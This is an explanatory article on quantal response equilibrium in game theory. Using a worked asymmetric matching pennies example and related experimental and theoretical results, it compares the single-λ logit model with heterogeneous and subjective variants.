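# Heterogeneous and subjective quantal response equilibrium: how each models differing choices and beliefs across players

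## Noisy choice in games and the logit quantal response equilibrium

Quantal response equilibrium (QRE) is a concept in game theory for players who choose better-paying actions more often than worse ones, but not always. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) introduced it in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, and experimental economists now use it widely where Nash equilibrium fits behaviour badly. In its usual form, QRE differs from Nash equilibrium only in this noisy choice, and a single number, the rationality parameter λ, describes how strongly every player responds to payoffs. Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer (2008) let λ differ between players in *Heterogeneous Quantal Response Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchies*. Players share a correct view of these differences in heterogeneous QRE, but in subjective QRE they hold their own views, which may be wrong.

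### A small game and its Nash equilibrium

A game in strategic form consists of a set of players, a list of actions for each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. The players choose at the same time, without seeing each other's choices. The example here is a two-player game from a laboratory experiment in Goeree and Louis's *M Equilibrium* (2018). Each cell lists Row's payoff first and Column's second.

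| | Column plays A | Column plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays A** | 20, 10 | 10, 60 |
| **Row plays B** | 10, 20 | 20, 10 |

Games of this kind are called asymmetric matching pennies. Row does better when the two actions match, and Column does better when they differ. Column's largest prize, 60, comes from playing B when Row plays A. "Row" and "Column" are roles, and in an experiment many different people play each one.

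No pair of definite actions is stable in this game. If Row plays A, Column wants B; against B, Row wants B as well; Column then wants A, and so Row goes back to A. A player can also randomise, and a probability distribution over one's own actions is a mixed strategy. Let q be the probability that Row plays A and p the probability that Column plays A. An action's expected payoff is the average of its payoffs, weighted by the probabilities of what the other player does. For Row:

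- A pays 20p + 10(1 − p) = 10 + 10p
- B pays 10p + 20(1 − p) = 20 − 10p

The difference, A minus B, is 10(2p − 1). For Column, A yields 10q + 20(1 − q) = 20 − 10q and B yields 60q + 10(1 − q) = 10 + 50q, a difference of 10 − 60q. The rest of the analysis depends on the game's payoffs only through these two differences.

A best response is a choice with the highest expected payoff, given a player's beliefs about the other player. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of (possibly mixed) strategies in which each is a best response to the others. Row is willing to randomise only if A and B have the same expected payoff, which requires p = 1/2. Column is willing to randomise only if 10 − 60q = 0, so q = 1/6. The pair p = 1/2, q = 1/6 is the game's only Nash equilibrium.

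In the Nash equilibrium, each player's probability of choosing an action depends only on the other player's payoffs, because it must keep the other player indifferent. If Column's prize rises from 60 to 600, Column still plays A half the time, and only Row's behaviour changes. Real players do not behave like this. *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018) discusses a similar game in which Row earns 10 for matching on Heads and only 2 for matching on Tails. Nash equilibrium has Row choosing Heads exactly half the time. In laboratory experiments, the larger payoff draws Row players to Heads clearly more often than that, and Column players choose Tails well below the 90 per cent of the time that equilibrium requires.

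### The logit response

QRE keeps the expected payoffs and replaces the best response with a smoother rule. The idea comes from mathematical psychology, where experimenters asked people to judge which of two lights was brighter or which of two sounds was louder. People nearly always got large differences right and often got small ones wrong. With expected payoff in the place of brightness, the most common version is the logit response: the probability of an action is proportional to exp(λ × its expected payoff). With two actions this becomes

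Pr(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ × (payoff of A − payoff of B))).

At λ = 0, payoffs have no effect and each action has probability 1/2 (1/n with n actions). As λ goes to infinity, the probability of the better action goes to 1, so the logit response approaches the best response. If A's payoff is 10 points higher than B's and λ is 0.1, the odds in favour of A are exp(1), or about 2.7 to 1, which is a probability of 0.73. With the same 10-point difference, the probability is 0.993 at λ = 0.5 and only 0.525 at λ = 0.01. At any positive λ, an error is less likely the more points it loses. Only payoff differences enter the rule, so adding the same constant to both actions' payoffs does not change the probabilities.

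A value of λ is meaningful only with its unit, because λ multiplies a payoff: λ = 0.1 per point is the same as λ = 10 per hundred points. Estimates from experiments that pay in different currencies can be compared only after they are converted to a common unit. Goeree and colleagues add that even after conversion, there is no strong reason to expect a value that fits one experiment to fit another with different subjects and a different payment scheme.

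Changing the unit in which payoffs are written is harmless, but changing the real stakes alters the logit predictions. If an experimenter doubles the real value of every outcome and the players' λ stays fixed, their logit responses change exactly as if λ had doubled, while the Nash equilibrium does not move. This makes the logit form testable. McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber (2000), in *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior in 2x2 Games*, varied payoff magnitudes in asymmetric two-by-two games and found little support for the predicted effects.

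### Where the noise comes from

Many economists read the logit rule as a description of mistakes, but it can also describe people who make none. Suppose each person's true payoff from an action is the payoff in the table plus a private disturbance, such as a passing mood or a liking for the letter B. The person knows the disturbance and chooses the action with the highest total. An outsider sees only the payoffs in the table, so the choices look random.

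The disturbances can be written as ε(A)/λ and ε(B)/λ, so the person picks A when the payoff difference, A minus B, exceeds (ε(B) − ε(A))/λ. If the two ε's are independent draws from the same extreme value distribution (a standard bell-like curve with a longer right tail), their difference follows the logistic distribution, and the probability of picking A is exactly the logit formula above. Normally distributed disturbances would give the probit rule instead, which has much the same shape. On this reading, a larger λ means smaller disturbances. At λ = 0.1, the difference between the two disturbances has a standard deviation of about 18 points, which is large compared with Row's payoff difference (never more than 10 points) but modest compared with Column's (up to 50).

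Liu and Maccheroni (2023), in *Rationalization, Quantal Response Equilibrium, and Robust Action Distributions in Populations*, insist on separating these readings because one assumes fully rational individuals and the other does not. Their example of a disturbance is a person's underlying health in a decision about vaccination. Each person knows their own health, while everyone else knows only its distribution in the population. Both readings lead to the same predicted action frequencies in a logit QRE, but they differ on what a high λ means. On the first reading, the person is skilled, and on the second, their private motives are weak relative to the money.

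The disturbances also raised a worry about whether any data could contradict QRE. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved that without tight enough restrictions on the disturbances, QRE can reproduce any pattern of behaviour in any single game. In an example adapted from Goeree and colleagues, one action pays 1 and another pays 2. The better action has no disturbance, while the worse one has a disturbance of +2 nine times in ten and −18 the tenth time. That disturbance averages zero, yet people choose the worse action 90 per cent of the time.

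The standard defence is to require that the disturbances for different actions be independent and identically distributed. Neither action then has a built-in advantage, so the one with the higher expected payoff is always more likely to be chosen. In the running game, this rules out most outcomes. If q were below 1/6, A would be Column's better action, so p would exceed 1/2. That would make A better for Row too, so q would have to exceed 1/2, which is a contradiction. So q is at least 1/6, which makes B (weakly) better for Column. It follows that p is at most 1/2, and therefore that q is also at most 1/2. The permitted region covers one sixth of all possible pairs (p, q), whatever the shape of the disturbances and even if the two roles have different values of λ.

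### Quantal response equilibrium as a fixed point

A logit response needs a belief to respond to. In a QRE that belief is the other player's actual choice probability, which is itself a logit response to the first player's probability. For the running game the two conditions are

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−10λ(2p − 1)))

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(10 − 60q))).

A pair (p, q) that satisfies both equations is a fixed point, meaning that substituting it into the right-hand sides gives the same pair on the left. In a general game, let U(i, j) be player i's expected payoff from action j when all the other players choose with their equilibrium probabilities. A logit QRE is a set of probabilities in which every player i takes each action j with probability exp(λU(i, j)) divided by the sum of exp(λU(i, k)) over all of i's actions k.

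Equations like these rarely have a closed-form solution, but they are easy to solve numerically. For λ = 0.1, one can start by guessing that Column plays A half the time. Row's two actions then have the same payoff, so q = 0.5. Against q = 0.5, Column's payoff from A is 20 points lower than from B, and the formula gives p = 1/(1 + exp(2)) = 0.119. This value then goes back into Row's equation, and the process repeats.

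| Round | Row's q, given the previous p | Column's p, given that q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.119 |
| 2 | 0.318 | 0.287 |
| 3 | 0.395 | 0.203 |
| 4 | 0.355 | 0.244 |
| 5 | 0.375 | 0.223 |
| Limit | 0.368 | 0.230 |

Each round overshoots in the opposite direction by about half as much as the one before, and the values settle at p ≈ 0.230 and q ≈ 0.368. Each value is the logit response to the other at λ = 0.1. When p = 0.230, Row loses 5.4 points by playing A, which gives q = 0.368. When q = 0.368, Column loses 12.1 points by playing A, which gives p = 0.230. This solution is unique because Row's q rises with p while Column's p falls with q, so the two curves cross only once.

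The rounds are a method of calculation, not a theory of how people learn. They stop working at higher λ because the overshoots grow instead of shrinking, as already happens at λ = 0.2. One then has to search for the crossing point directly, for instance by trying every value of p on a fine grid in a spreadsheet, as Goeree and colleagues suggest. Doing this for several values of λ gives the following results.

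| λ | Column's p | Row's q |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.02 | 0.404 | 0.490 |
| 0.05 | 0.299 | 0.450 |
| 0.1 | 0.230 | 0.368 |
| 0.2 | 0.241 | 0.262 |
| 0.5 | 0.353 | 0.187 |
| 1 | 0.421 | 0.172 |
| no limit (Nash) | 0.500 | 0.167 |

As λ rises, Row's probability of playing A falls steadily from one half to its Nash value, while Column's falls below a quarter and then returns to one half. When λ is low, Row plays A nearly half the time, so Column's prize of 60 makes B attractive, and a small increase in λ leads Column to play B more often. As λ rises further, Row responds to Column's frequent B by playing B more often too, which makes Column less likely to win the prize. At λ = 0.1, Column plays B 77 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent in the Nash equilibrium. Laboratory subjects are similarly drawn to their own large payoffs, an effect that Nash equilibrium rules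 out.

Doubling every payoff in the game at λ = 0.1 gives the probabilities the table lists for λ = 0.2, so Row's probability of A should fall from 0.368 to 0.262 while Column's hardly changes.

### Two assumptions in one equilibrium

QRE assumes that people respond noisily to their beliefs and that those beliefs are correct. These two assumptions are largely unrelated, and Goeree and Louis assign the first to the "QR" in the name and the second to the "E". Nash equilibrium also assumes correct beliefs, so QRE relaxes only its requirement of perfect maximisation.

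A player can satisfy the first claim without the second. A Row player with λ = 0.1 who thinks that Column tosses a fair coin will play A half the time, and a Column player who thinks the same of Row will play A with probability 0.119. Both respond to their beliefs as the logit rule requires. Column's belief happens to be true, but Row's is false, because Column plays A with probability 0.119, not 0.5. These choices, which are the first line of the calculation above, are therefore not an equilibrium.

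Goeree and Louis object to the second claim. First, QRE is about people who make mistakes, so it is strange to assume they can solve a pair of equations that even a perfectly rational player could solve only approximately. Second, players' beliefs have to be exactly right, because any small error shifts the response and breaks the fixed point. Nash equilibrium often doesn't require such exact beliefs. For example, if one action is best whatever the other side does, a player can believe anything and still choose it.

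The objection is strongest for a game that people play once. When they play repeatedly, they do not need to solve anything, because they can watch how often opponents choose each action. Goeree and colleagues describe the equilibrium as a state in which nothing remains to learn, since beliefs match those frequencies. Whether players in a given experiment reach that state is an empirical question.

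Reasoning alone can sometimes lead players to the QRE. Liu and Maccheroni assume that every player maximises their own payoff, including the disturbance, that everyone believes the others do this, believes that the others believe it, and so on, and that the distribution of disturbances is common knowledge. They do not assume that players have correct beliefs about each other's choices. In the running game at λ = 0.1, Row's probability of A must lie between 0.27 and 0.73, whatever Row believes about Column. Column can work this out, so Column's probability must lie between 0.03 and 0.35. Row can work that out in turn, which narrows Row's range to between 0.28 and 0.43. The ranges keep shrinking until only the QRE is left, so here correct beliefs follow from the other assumptions.

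At λ = 0.5 the same argument barely narrows Row's probability, which could still be anything from 0.007 to 0.993 after any number of steps, because players who respond precisely act very differently when their beliefs differ. Liu and Maccheroni find the same failure in a matching pennies game with one payoff of 9 and a λ of 5. So the more precisely people respond, the more QRE in games like this depends on simply assuming that their beliefs are right.

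### What a single λ implies about individuals

Suppose sixteen people play the game in a laboratory, eight in each role, all with λ = 0.1. In equilibrium, all eight Row players choose A with probability 0.368, and all correctly believe that a Column player will choose A with probability 0.230. The Column players are also identical to each other. If the two roles had different values of λ, the numbers would change, but players within each role would still be alike.

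Their actual choices will still differ, just as people tossing the same biased coin get different results, but only within limits. If the noise is independent across rounds, a Row player should choose A about three times in eight rounds, give or take one or two. The chance of a player choosing A in all eight is one in three thousand, so a group with several such players and several who never chose A would be strong evidence against a common λ.

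The model allows no such variation in beliefs. Experimenters can ask subjects how likely they think each action is and pay them for accuracy. If every Row player holds the equilibrium belief and reports it truthfully, they all report 23 per cent. Goeree and Louis consider this much agreement so unrealistic that any experiment measuring beliefs will reject it. One could allow for careless or rounded reports, but that would add to the model, which has noise only in choices.

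In 1995, McKelvey and Palfrey took the statistical models of discrete choice that econometricians were already using for individual decisions and applied them to games. Players in their model choose according to relative expected payoffs and assume that others do too. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that an equilibrium always exists. For the logit version, they showed that the equilibria approach Nash equilibria as the noise vanishes, though some Nash equilibria may not be approached this way. In almost every game, the path of equilibria that starts from uniformly random choice at λ = 0 selects a single Nash equilibrium. They then fitted the model to data from a variety of experiments by maximum likelihood, choosing the λ that makes the observed choices most probable. The data included Jack Ochs's asymmetric matching pennies games, which the computing tutorial *Doing statistical game theory*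 uses as its first worked example.

Using one λ for everybody suited that work because it kept the model to a single free parameter, and the data to explain were mostly the average frequencies of each action. The theory doesn't require a common λ, however, and Rogers and colleagues credit the 1995 paper itself with the basic insight that QRE could allow for differences between individuals. Allowing for these differences takes more than writing a separate λ into each person's logit response. A Row player who faces an unknown Column player then also needs a belief about which values of λ Column players have, and the two equations above don't include one.

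## Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium, in which rationality differs and beliefs are shared

In heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium (HQRE), each player knows their own λ but nobody else's. The true distribution of λ is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. People in the same role therefore have the same beliefs but differ in how they respond to payoffs.

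### The definition

In Rogers and colleagues' model, nature independently draws a type λ_i for each player i before play, from a distribution with density f_i on the nonnegative numbers. Only player i observes λ_i.

Each type responds to payoffs by the logit rule. If U(i, j) is player i's expected payoff from action j, then type λ of player i takes that action with probability

p(i, j, λ) = exp(λU(i, j)) / Σ exp(λU(i, k)),

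where the sum runs over all of i's actions k. A strategy in this model is the whole function p, which gives choice probabilities for every λ the player might have drawn.

Opponents cannot see λ. For them, the probability that player i takes action j is the average over i's possible types:

σ(i, j) = ∫ p(i, j, λ) f_i(λ) dλ.

These averages make up player i's induced mixed strategy, a term that Rogers and colleagues take from John Harsanyi. The expected payoffs U(i, j) in the logit rule are player i's payoffs when every other player chooses with the probabilities σ. An HQRE is a set of strategies in which the players' logit responses to these averages produce the same averages.

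A player needs to know only the average of the other side's choice probabilities, because expected payoffs are linear in them. Suppose Column is equally likely to be someone who plays A 50 per cent of the time or someone who plays it 6 per cent of the time. For Row, this is the same as facing a person who plays A 28 per cent of the time. Goeree and Louis therefore describe HQRE as having an equilibrium condition on choices, as ordinary QRE does. So players who have watched enough opponents to know the average frequency of A could be in an HQRE without ever thinking about λ.

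With three or more players, it also matters that the draws are independent. If two opponents came from the same class and were either both sharp or both careless, a third player could not find the probability of their joint action by multiplying their average choice probabilities.

Rogers and colleagues mostly treat λ as skill, and they point out that equilibrium models usually leave out differences in skill because they assume all players are equally rational. The interpretation with private disturbances also applies here, and it makes HQRE a Bayesian equilibrium, the standard concept for games with private information.

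### Two types in the running game

Suppose that half of the people in each role have λ = 0 and half have λ = 0.2. The mean is 0.1, the value used for the single-λ equilibrium above. The random type (λ = 0) plays A half the time whatever happens, while the responsive type (λ = 0.2) follows the logit formula. As before, q is Row's average probability of A and p is Column's:

q = 0.25 + 0.5 / (1 + exp(−2(2p − 1)))

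p = 0.25 + 0.5 / (1 + exp(−0.2(10 − 60q))).

The same back-and-forth calculation as before settles at q ≈ 0.397 and p ≈ 0.280.

| | Row | Column |
|---|---|---|
| Expected points lost by playing A | 4.4 | 13.8 |
| Probability of A, random type | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Probability of A, responsive type | 0.293 | 0.060 |
| Average probability of A | 0.397 | 0.280 |

When everyone has λ = 0.1, the equilibrium is q = 0.368 and p = 0.230. The mixed population has the same mean λ, but its average choice probabilities are closer to 0.5 in both roles.

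If the two types are 0.05 and 0.15 instead, the equilibrium is q ≈ 0.375 and p ≈ 0.241. Halving the spread removes about three quarters of the difference, and as the spread goes to zero the HQRE turns into the ordinary logit QRE. This holds in any game when the distribution for every player shrinks to the same single value. If each role's distribution shrinks to a different value, the result is a QRE with one λ per role. (Strictly, the definition requires smooth densities, which rules out both single values and the two-type example. Smooth densities can come as close to either as one likes.)

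Random players can also weaken the effect of higher stakes, because doubling all payoffs does not change how they play. With them included, doubling payoffs lowers Row's average probability of A from 0.397 to 0.316, a drop of 8 percentage points, compared with 11 points when everyone has λ = 0.1. This kind of heterogeneity therefore explains only a small part of why McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber found so little evidence of payoff-magnitude effects.

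As the stakes rise, the responsive types come close to best responding, but the averages never reach the Nash equilibrium. The random Row players alone keep q at 0.25 or above. Column is indifferent only at q = 1/6, so B is strictly better for Column and every responsive Column player chooses it, which leaves p at 0.25 instead of the Nash value of 1/2. B is then strictly better for Row too, so every responsive Row player chooses it and q is 0.25. In this game the gap remains whenever more than a third of players are random. If fewer are random, the responsive Row players can play A rarely enough to bring q down to 1/6, and the averages approach the Nash equilibrium.

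### Why an equilibrium always exists

An HQRE consists of one function for each player, defined over infinitely many possible values of λ. Proving directly that a consistent set of functions exists would require a fixed-point theorem for spaces of functions. Rogers and colleagues avoid this by looking for a fixed point among the average choice probabilities, which are a finite list of numbers.

The argument starts with any list of average probabilities, one for each action of each player. The list determines every expected payoff, and these payoffs determine the logit response of every type. Averaging the responses over the distribution of types gives a new list. In the running game, the procedure takes one pair (p, q) and returns another.

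Each step is continuous. Expected payoffs are sums of products of probabilities, and the logit response is a smooth function of payoffs. Averaging over types preserves continuity because probabilities never exceed one. The procedure is thus a continuous map from the set of possible lists to itself. That set is closed, bounded and convex, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem the map leaves some list unchanged. Putting the averages in that list into the logit formula gives each type's choice probabilities, which form an HQRE.

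The proof covers every game with finitely many players and actions. It does not show that the equilibrium is unique, and coordination games can have several equilibria. The running game has only one, for the same reason as with a single λ.

### One belief and one ranking of the actions

In HQRE, players in the same role share the same beliefs and differ only in λ, which determines how strongly they favour the better option. All Row players believe that Column plays A with probability 0.280, so they all calculate that A yields 12.8 points and B yields 17.2. The random type splits evenly between A and B, the responsive type plays B 71 per cent of the time, and a person with a very high λ would almost always play B. No Row player chooses A more than half the time, however low their λ.

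In any HQRE, two people in the same role have the same expected payoffs U(i, j), so if action 1 has a higher expected payoff than action 2, every type with positive λ takes action 1 more often. With more than two actions, the restriction is tighter, because the logarithm of the odds between any two actions is λ times the difference in their expected payoffs. If three actions have expected payoffs of 20, 10 and 0, then for every player the odds of the best action over the middle one equal the odds of the middle one over the worst. Both are 2.7 to 1 at λ = 0.1 and 7.4 to 1 at λ = 0.2. If an experimenter estimated these two odds for each person and plotted one against the other, everyone would fall on a single line, ordered by λ.

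In the running game, individual data under the two-type HQRE would look different from data generated by a single λ. Suppose each Column player plays eight rounds with independent noise. Under the two-type HQRE, 31 per cent of them never choose A, and 18 per cent choose it five times or more. If every Column player instead chose A with probability 0.280, the figures would be 7 and 4 per cent. The average frequency of A is the same in both cases, and only its spread across people differs.

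The spread has a limit on one side. A player is most likely to choose A in all eight rounds if they choose at random, and even then the chance is only 1 in 256. HQRE can therefore account for several people who never play A, but several who always play it would be hard to explain. A responsive player would prefer A, which everyone else in that role considers worse, only if they held a different belief or liked A itself.

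Because beliefs are correct, players with a higher λ always have a higher expected payoff. In the Row role, the responsive type earns an average of 15.9 points per round and the random type earns 15.0. In the Column role, the responsive type earns 29.0 and the random type earns 22.9. The gap is larger because mistakes lose Column more points. Experimenters who measure individual earnings could test whether the same people consistently do well and whether the differences are largest where mistakes reduce earnings most.

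### Why a mixed population is not one logit player

Experimenters usually pool the choices of everyone in a role and fit a single λ to them. If people differ in rationality, the fitted λ depends on the game's payoffs. With the two types in the running example, the averages are as follows.

| Points by which one action is better | Share choosing it, two-type population | Share choosing it if everyone has λ = 0.1 | Single λ that matches the two-type population |
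|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.525 | 0.525 | 0.100 |
| 5 | 0.616 | 0.622 | 0.094 |
| 10 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.080 |
| 20 | 0.741 | 0.881 | 0.053 |
| 50 | 0.750 | 0.993 | 0.022 |

The mean λ is 0.1 in every row. When the payoff difference is tiny, the single λ matches the mean. When it is large, the responsive types make almost no mistakes, so increasing it further hardly changes their choices, while the random types still choose wrongly half the time. The share of correct choices therefore levels off at 75 per cent. A single logit player would make that many mistakes at a large payoff difference only if its λ were low.

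Ignoring heterogeneity can make roles appear to differ in rationality when they don't. In the two-type equilibrium, Row loses 4.4 points by choosing the worse action and Column loses 13.8. An analyst who fitted a separate λ to each role would get about 0.095 for Row and 0.069 for Column, and might conclude that people become less rational when they play Column, although both roles contain the same mix of people.

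Golman (2011), in *Homogeneity Bias in Models of Discrete Choice with Bounded Rationality*, proved more generally that when people's λ values differ, the single λ that reproduces their average choice is below the mean of the true values. The proof covers symmetric two-action games played by a large population of people who meet at random. It assumes that everyone follows the same kind of response rule with their own λ, that the population is in equilibrium, and that the two actions have different equilibrium payoffs. The rule can be logit or any other in which the difference between the private disturbances to the two actions has a single-peaked distribution.

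The proof relies on the response curve flattening as λ rises. When one action is better by 10 points, the probability of choosing it is 0.5 at λ = 0, 0.731 at λ = 0.1 and 0.881 at λ = 0.2. Raising λ from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 15 percentage points to that probability, while lowering it to 0 subtracts 23. So a population split evenly between λ = 0 and λ = 0.2 makes more mistakes than one in which everyone has λ = 0.1. This flattening produces the bias, and it occurs for any single-peaked distribution.

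Golman also found that the fitted logit λ approaches the population mean as the payoff difference shrinks to zero, and approaches the lowest λ in the population, that of the least rational players, as the difference grows without limit. The lowest λ is zero in the two-type example, which is why the last column of the table keeps falling.

In one illustration, Golman uses Guyer and Rapoport's 1972 data on a game called "No Conflict", in which action A always pays 1 unit more than action B. Players chose A 90 per cent of the time. A single logit player would choose A at that rate, with odds of 9 to 1, if λ = ln 9, or about 2.2. If the population instead consists of two equal groups with different values of λ, the lower value must be at least ln 4, about 1.4, because even if the higher-λ group always chooses A, the lower-λ group must choose it at least 80 per cent of the time. The higher value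 could be anything from 2.2 to infinity, based on the data from this one game.

A single λ fitted to a mixed population in one game can predict badly in another. Suppose the two groups have λ values of about 1.39 and 461, which fit the 90 per cent figure, and the same people play the game again with every payoff divided by 100. The single λ of 2.2 predicts that they will choose A 50.5 per cent of the time. But the more responsive group would still choose it 99 per cent of the time, bringing the average to 75 per cent. A single λ would have to be about 108 to match that average. Golman proved more generally that, for any λ estimated from one two-action game and any other positive number, some population would produce that estimate in the first game and the other number in another game. Golman concludes that a single λ, wrongly fitted to a mixed population, has no predictive power across games.

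That conclusion is too strong for ordinary use. The theorem shows that for any change in the estimate, some population could produce it, and the example relies on values of λ more than 300 times apart. If the types in the running example were 0.05 and 0.15, the single λ would be 0.094 at a difference of 10 points and 0.065 at 50. The estimate drifts noticeably, but an analyst who used the first value in the second game would still predict 99 per cent correct choices when the true figure was 96. The size of the error from using a single λ depends on how widely people differ, which has to be measured by experiment.

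With more than two actions, the downward bias is no longer guaranteed. Golman ran 8,013 simulations with various payoffs and populations, fitting the single λ by maximum likelihood. The fitted λ was below the true mean in 93 per cent of them and was on average 85 per cent as large. The exceptions arise because changing λ also changes the equilibrium payoffs, and this effect can outweigh the bias. When Golman held the payoffs fixed, the single λ was below the mean every time.

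Golman calls the population version of the model "mixed logit equilibrium", following a 2005 conference paper by Tsakas, *Mixed Quantal Response Equilibria for Normal Form Games*. This version is a special case of HQRE for symmetric games in large populations. In HQRE generally, a player meets one opponent with a particular λ, so the opponent's actual choice probability can be 0.5 or 0.06 when its expected value is 0.28. In a large population, a player cares only about the average over everyone they might meet, which does not vary. According to Golman, Tsakas showed that mixtures of logit players can approximate other quantal response models.

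### When an average player exists

A single λ fails because it requires the average of several logit curves to be a logit curve. In *Quantal Response Equilibria with Heterogeneous Agents*, Golman (2011) asked when a noisy player who need not follow a logit curve can match the population. This "representative agent" must choose each action with the population's average probability in every game with a given number of actions, so the same response function has to work for all possible payoffs.

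A representative agent always exists if the population contains finitely many kinds of people, as long as the disturbances to different actions are allowed to depend on one another. With infinitely many kinds, a technical problem can occur because the average disturbance may be so spread out that it has no finite mean. Golman shows that a slightly weaker definition of an unbiased disturbance removes this problem.

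QRE is usually restricted by assuming that the disturbances to a player's different actions are independent and identically distributed. Even if every individual satisfies this restriction, there may be no representative agent who does. With two actions, there always is one. With four or more, there is none unless the differences between disturbances have the same distribution for every individual, which would mean the individuals don't really differ. With three actions, there is usually no such agent in Golman's examples, but Golman could not rule out special cases where there is one.

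Having four actions matters because they form two separate pairs. For any one person, the difference between the disturbances to actions 1 and 2 is independent of the difference between those to actions 3 and 4. Across the population, the two differences are dependent, because a person whose first difference is very large probably has a low λ, so the second is likely to be large as well. The representative agent has to reproduce this dependence, so its disturbances cannot be independent.

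The average of logit players' choices is not itself logit, as a single game with three actions shows. When the two-type population chooses between actions paying 20 and 10 points, the average odds in favour of the better one are 2.2 to 1. Adding a third action that pays 0 raises those odds to 2.7 to 1. Each individual's odds between the first two actions stay the same, but the random type chooses the new action a third of the time and the responsive type less than 2 per cent of the time, so responsive players make up a larger share of those still choosing between the first two. No single λ fits all three average choice probabilities, because the odds between the first and second actions imply a λ of 0.098 and those between the second and third imply 0.026.

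The average does keep some properties of the individuals. Golman considers four conditions that define a "regular" response:

- Every action has a positive probability.
- Probabilities change smoothly with payoffs.
- Raising an action's payoff makes it more likely.
- An action that pays more is more likely than one that pays less.

If every individual satisfies one of these properties, so does the representative agent. The last property gives HQRE most of its testable content for pooled data. If people in some role choose a worse action more often than a better one, given how their opponents actually play, the data contradict HQRE for every possible distribution of λ.

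In the running game, therefore, HQRE averages stay within the same one sixth of all pairs (p, q) that QRE allows with a separate λ for each role. In a single game with two actions, one cannot tell from pooled choices whether λ varies within a role, because any pair inside that region can be fitted exactly with one λ for each role. Detecting heterogeneity requires individual data, games with more actions or comparisons across several games. Rogers and colleagues fitted pooled frequencies from mostly three-action games. They could not reject a common λ in any single matrix game, but they could when they combined the games.

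If an experimenter assigns people to roles at random, both roles should have the same distribution of λ. The role that loses more by playing A must then play A less often. Column loses 60q − 10 points by playing A and Row loses 10(1 − 2p), so p must be smaller than q when 3q + p is greater than 1, and larger than q when it is less than 1. This restriction reduces the permitted share of all pairs from a sixth to at most a tenth. Golman derives the same kind of restriction for another matching pennies game and warns against assuming it when different populations fill the two roles.

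Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2018), in *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*, tested QRE without assuming the logit rule. Their 96 subjects played four card-matching games, which had three actions per player and differed only in Row's payoffs. The test checks whether choice probabilities move with expected payoffs from game to game. With two actions, this means that an action never becomes less likely when its payoff advantage grows. Melo and colleagues decisively rejected QRE for the pooled data, entirely because of choices in the Row role. They also tested each subject separately, using the subject's own play in the opposite role as a stand-in for their beliefs about opponents. In these tests, they rejected QRE for only 29 of the 96 subjects at the 5 per cent level.

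Melo and colleagues interpret this as a sign of substantial differences between subjects and link it to Golman's result on representative agents. But differences in λ alone would not explain it. Their test allows the disturbances to depend on one another across actions, so Golman's impossibility result does not apply. Each inequality in the test is also a sum of choice probabilities weighted by changes in expected payoffs, so if everyone satisfies it at the same expected payoffs, the average does too. A population in HQRE should therefore pass the pooled test, apart from sampling error and the fact that the three sessions did not all play the same games. The lower number of individual rejections is also weaker evidence than it looks, because each subject played a game for at most 20 rounds, which is often too little data to reveal a violation. The pooled result counts against HQRE as well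 as QRE, unless people's λ changed from one game to the next.

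## Subjective quantal response equilibrium, in which beliefs about others' rationality differ too

Subjective quantal response equilibrium (SQRE) keeps the types and the logit response of HQRE but lets players be wrong about how common each type is. Each player's belief about the distribution of λ among the others can depend on the player's own λ. Rogers and colleagues suggest the model for games people play only once, and for games so complex that experience has not yet made players' beliefs match actual choices.

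### The definition

Player k, having drawn type λ_k, believes that player i's λ has density f_i(λ | k, λ_k). This density can differ between two players who face the same opponent, and between two types of the same player. Rogers and colleagues require only that it be smooth, be defined on the nonnegative numbers, and have finite moments, like an exponential or a log-normal.

As in HQRE, a strategy p(i, j, λ) gives the probability that type λ of player i takes action j. Type λ_k of player k knows this function and averages it using their own belief:

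σ(i, j | k, λ_k) = ∫ p(i, j, λ) f_i(λ | k, λ_k) dλ.

The result is the probability with which this type expects player i to take action j. Now let U(k, m | λ_k) be player k's expected payoff from action m if every other player chooses, independently, with the probabilities that type λ_k expects. The type's own choice is the logit response to these payoffs:

p(k, m, λ_k) = exp(λ_k U(k, m | λ_k)) / Σ exp(λ_k U(k, n | λ_k)),

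where the sum runs over all of k's actions n. A set of strategies is an SQRE if all of this holds together for every player, every action and every λ_k from zero up.

In the last formula, λ_k multiplies the payoffs, as in HQRE, and also determines the belief used to calculate them. Two types in the same role can therefore rank the actions differently, which HQRE does not allow. But two people with the same role and the same λ still share one belief.

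Strategies depend on players' beliefs about the distribution of λ, so the definition does not include the true distribution. A researcher needs the true distribution only to turn the strategies into predicted choice frequencies. If an experimenter replaced half of the subjects with more careful ones and nobody's beliefs changed, each type would behave as before and only the choice frequencies would change. In HQRE, everyone would know about the replacement and respond to it.

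HQRE is the special case in which f_i(λ | k, λ_k) equals the true density f_i for every pair of players and every type. All players then expect the same choice probabilities from player i, and a player's own λ no longer affects U.

### Right about each type, wrong about the mix

Players in an SQRE agree on how each type behaves and disagree only on how common each type is. In the HQRE example, half the people in each role have λ = 0 and half have λ = 0.2. Suppose the population is the same, but everyone believes that 80 per cent of the people in the other role choose at random. The same back-and-forth calculation as before gives the following.

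| Probability of A | Row | Column |
|---|---|---|
| Random type | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Responsive type | 0.406 | 0.022 |
| Average that the other role expects | 0.481 | 0.404 |
| Actual average | 0.453 | 0.261 |
| Average in HQRE, where everyone knows the true mix | 0.397 | 0.280 |

Row players correctly believe that a responsive Column player chooses A about 2 per cent of the time. Only because they overestimate the number of random players, they expect Column to choose A 40 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 26. They therefore think B is better for them by 1.9 points, when it is really better by 4.8, and they play A more often than they would in HQRE.

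Goeree and Louis therefore place SQRE's equilibrium condition on strategies instead of on choices, where HQRE places it. Expected choice frequencies can then be wrong, but only within limits, because each expectation is an average over what the types actually do. In this example, Row must expect Column to play A with a probability between 0.022 and 0.5.

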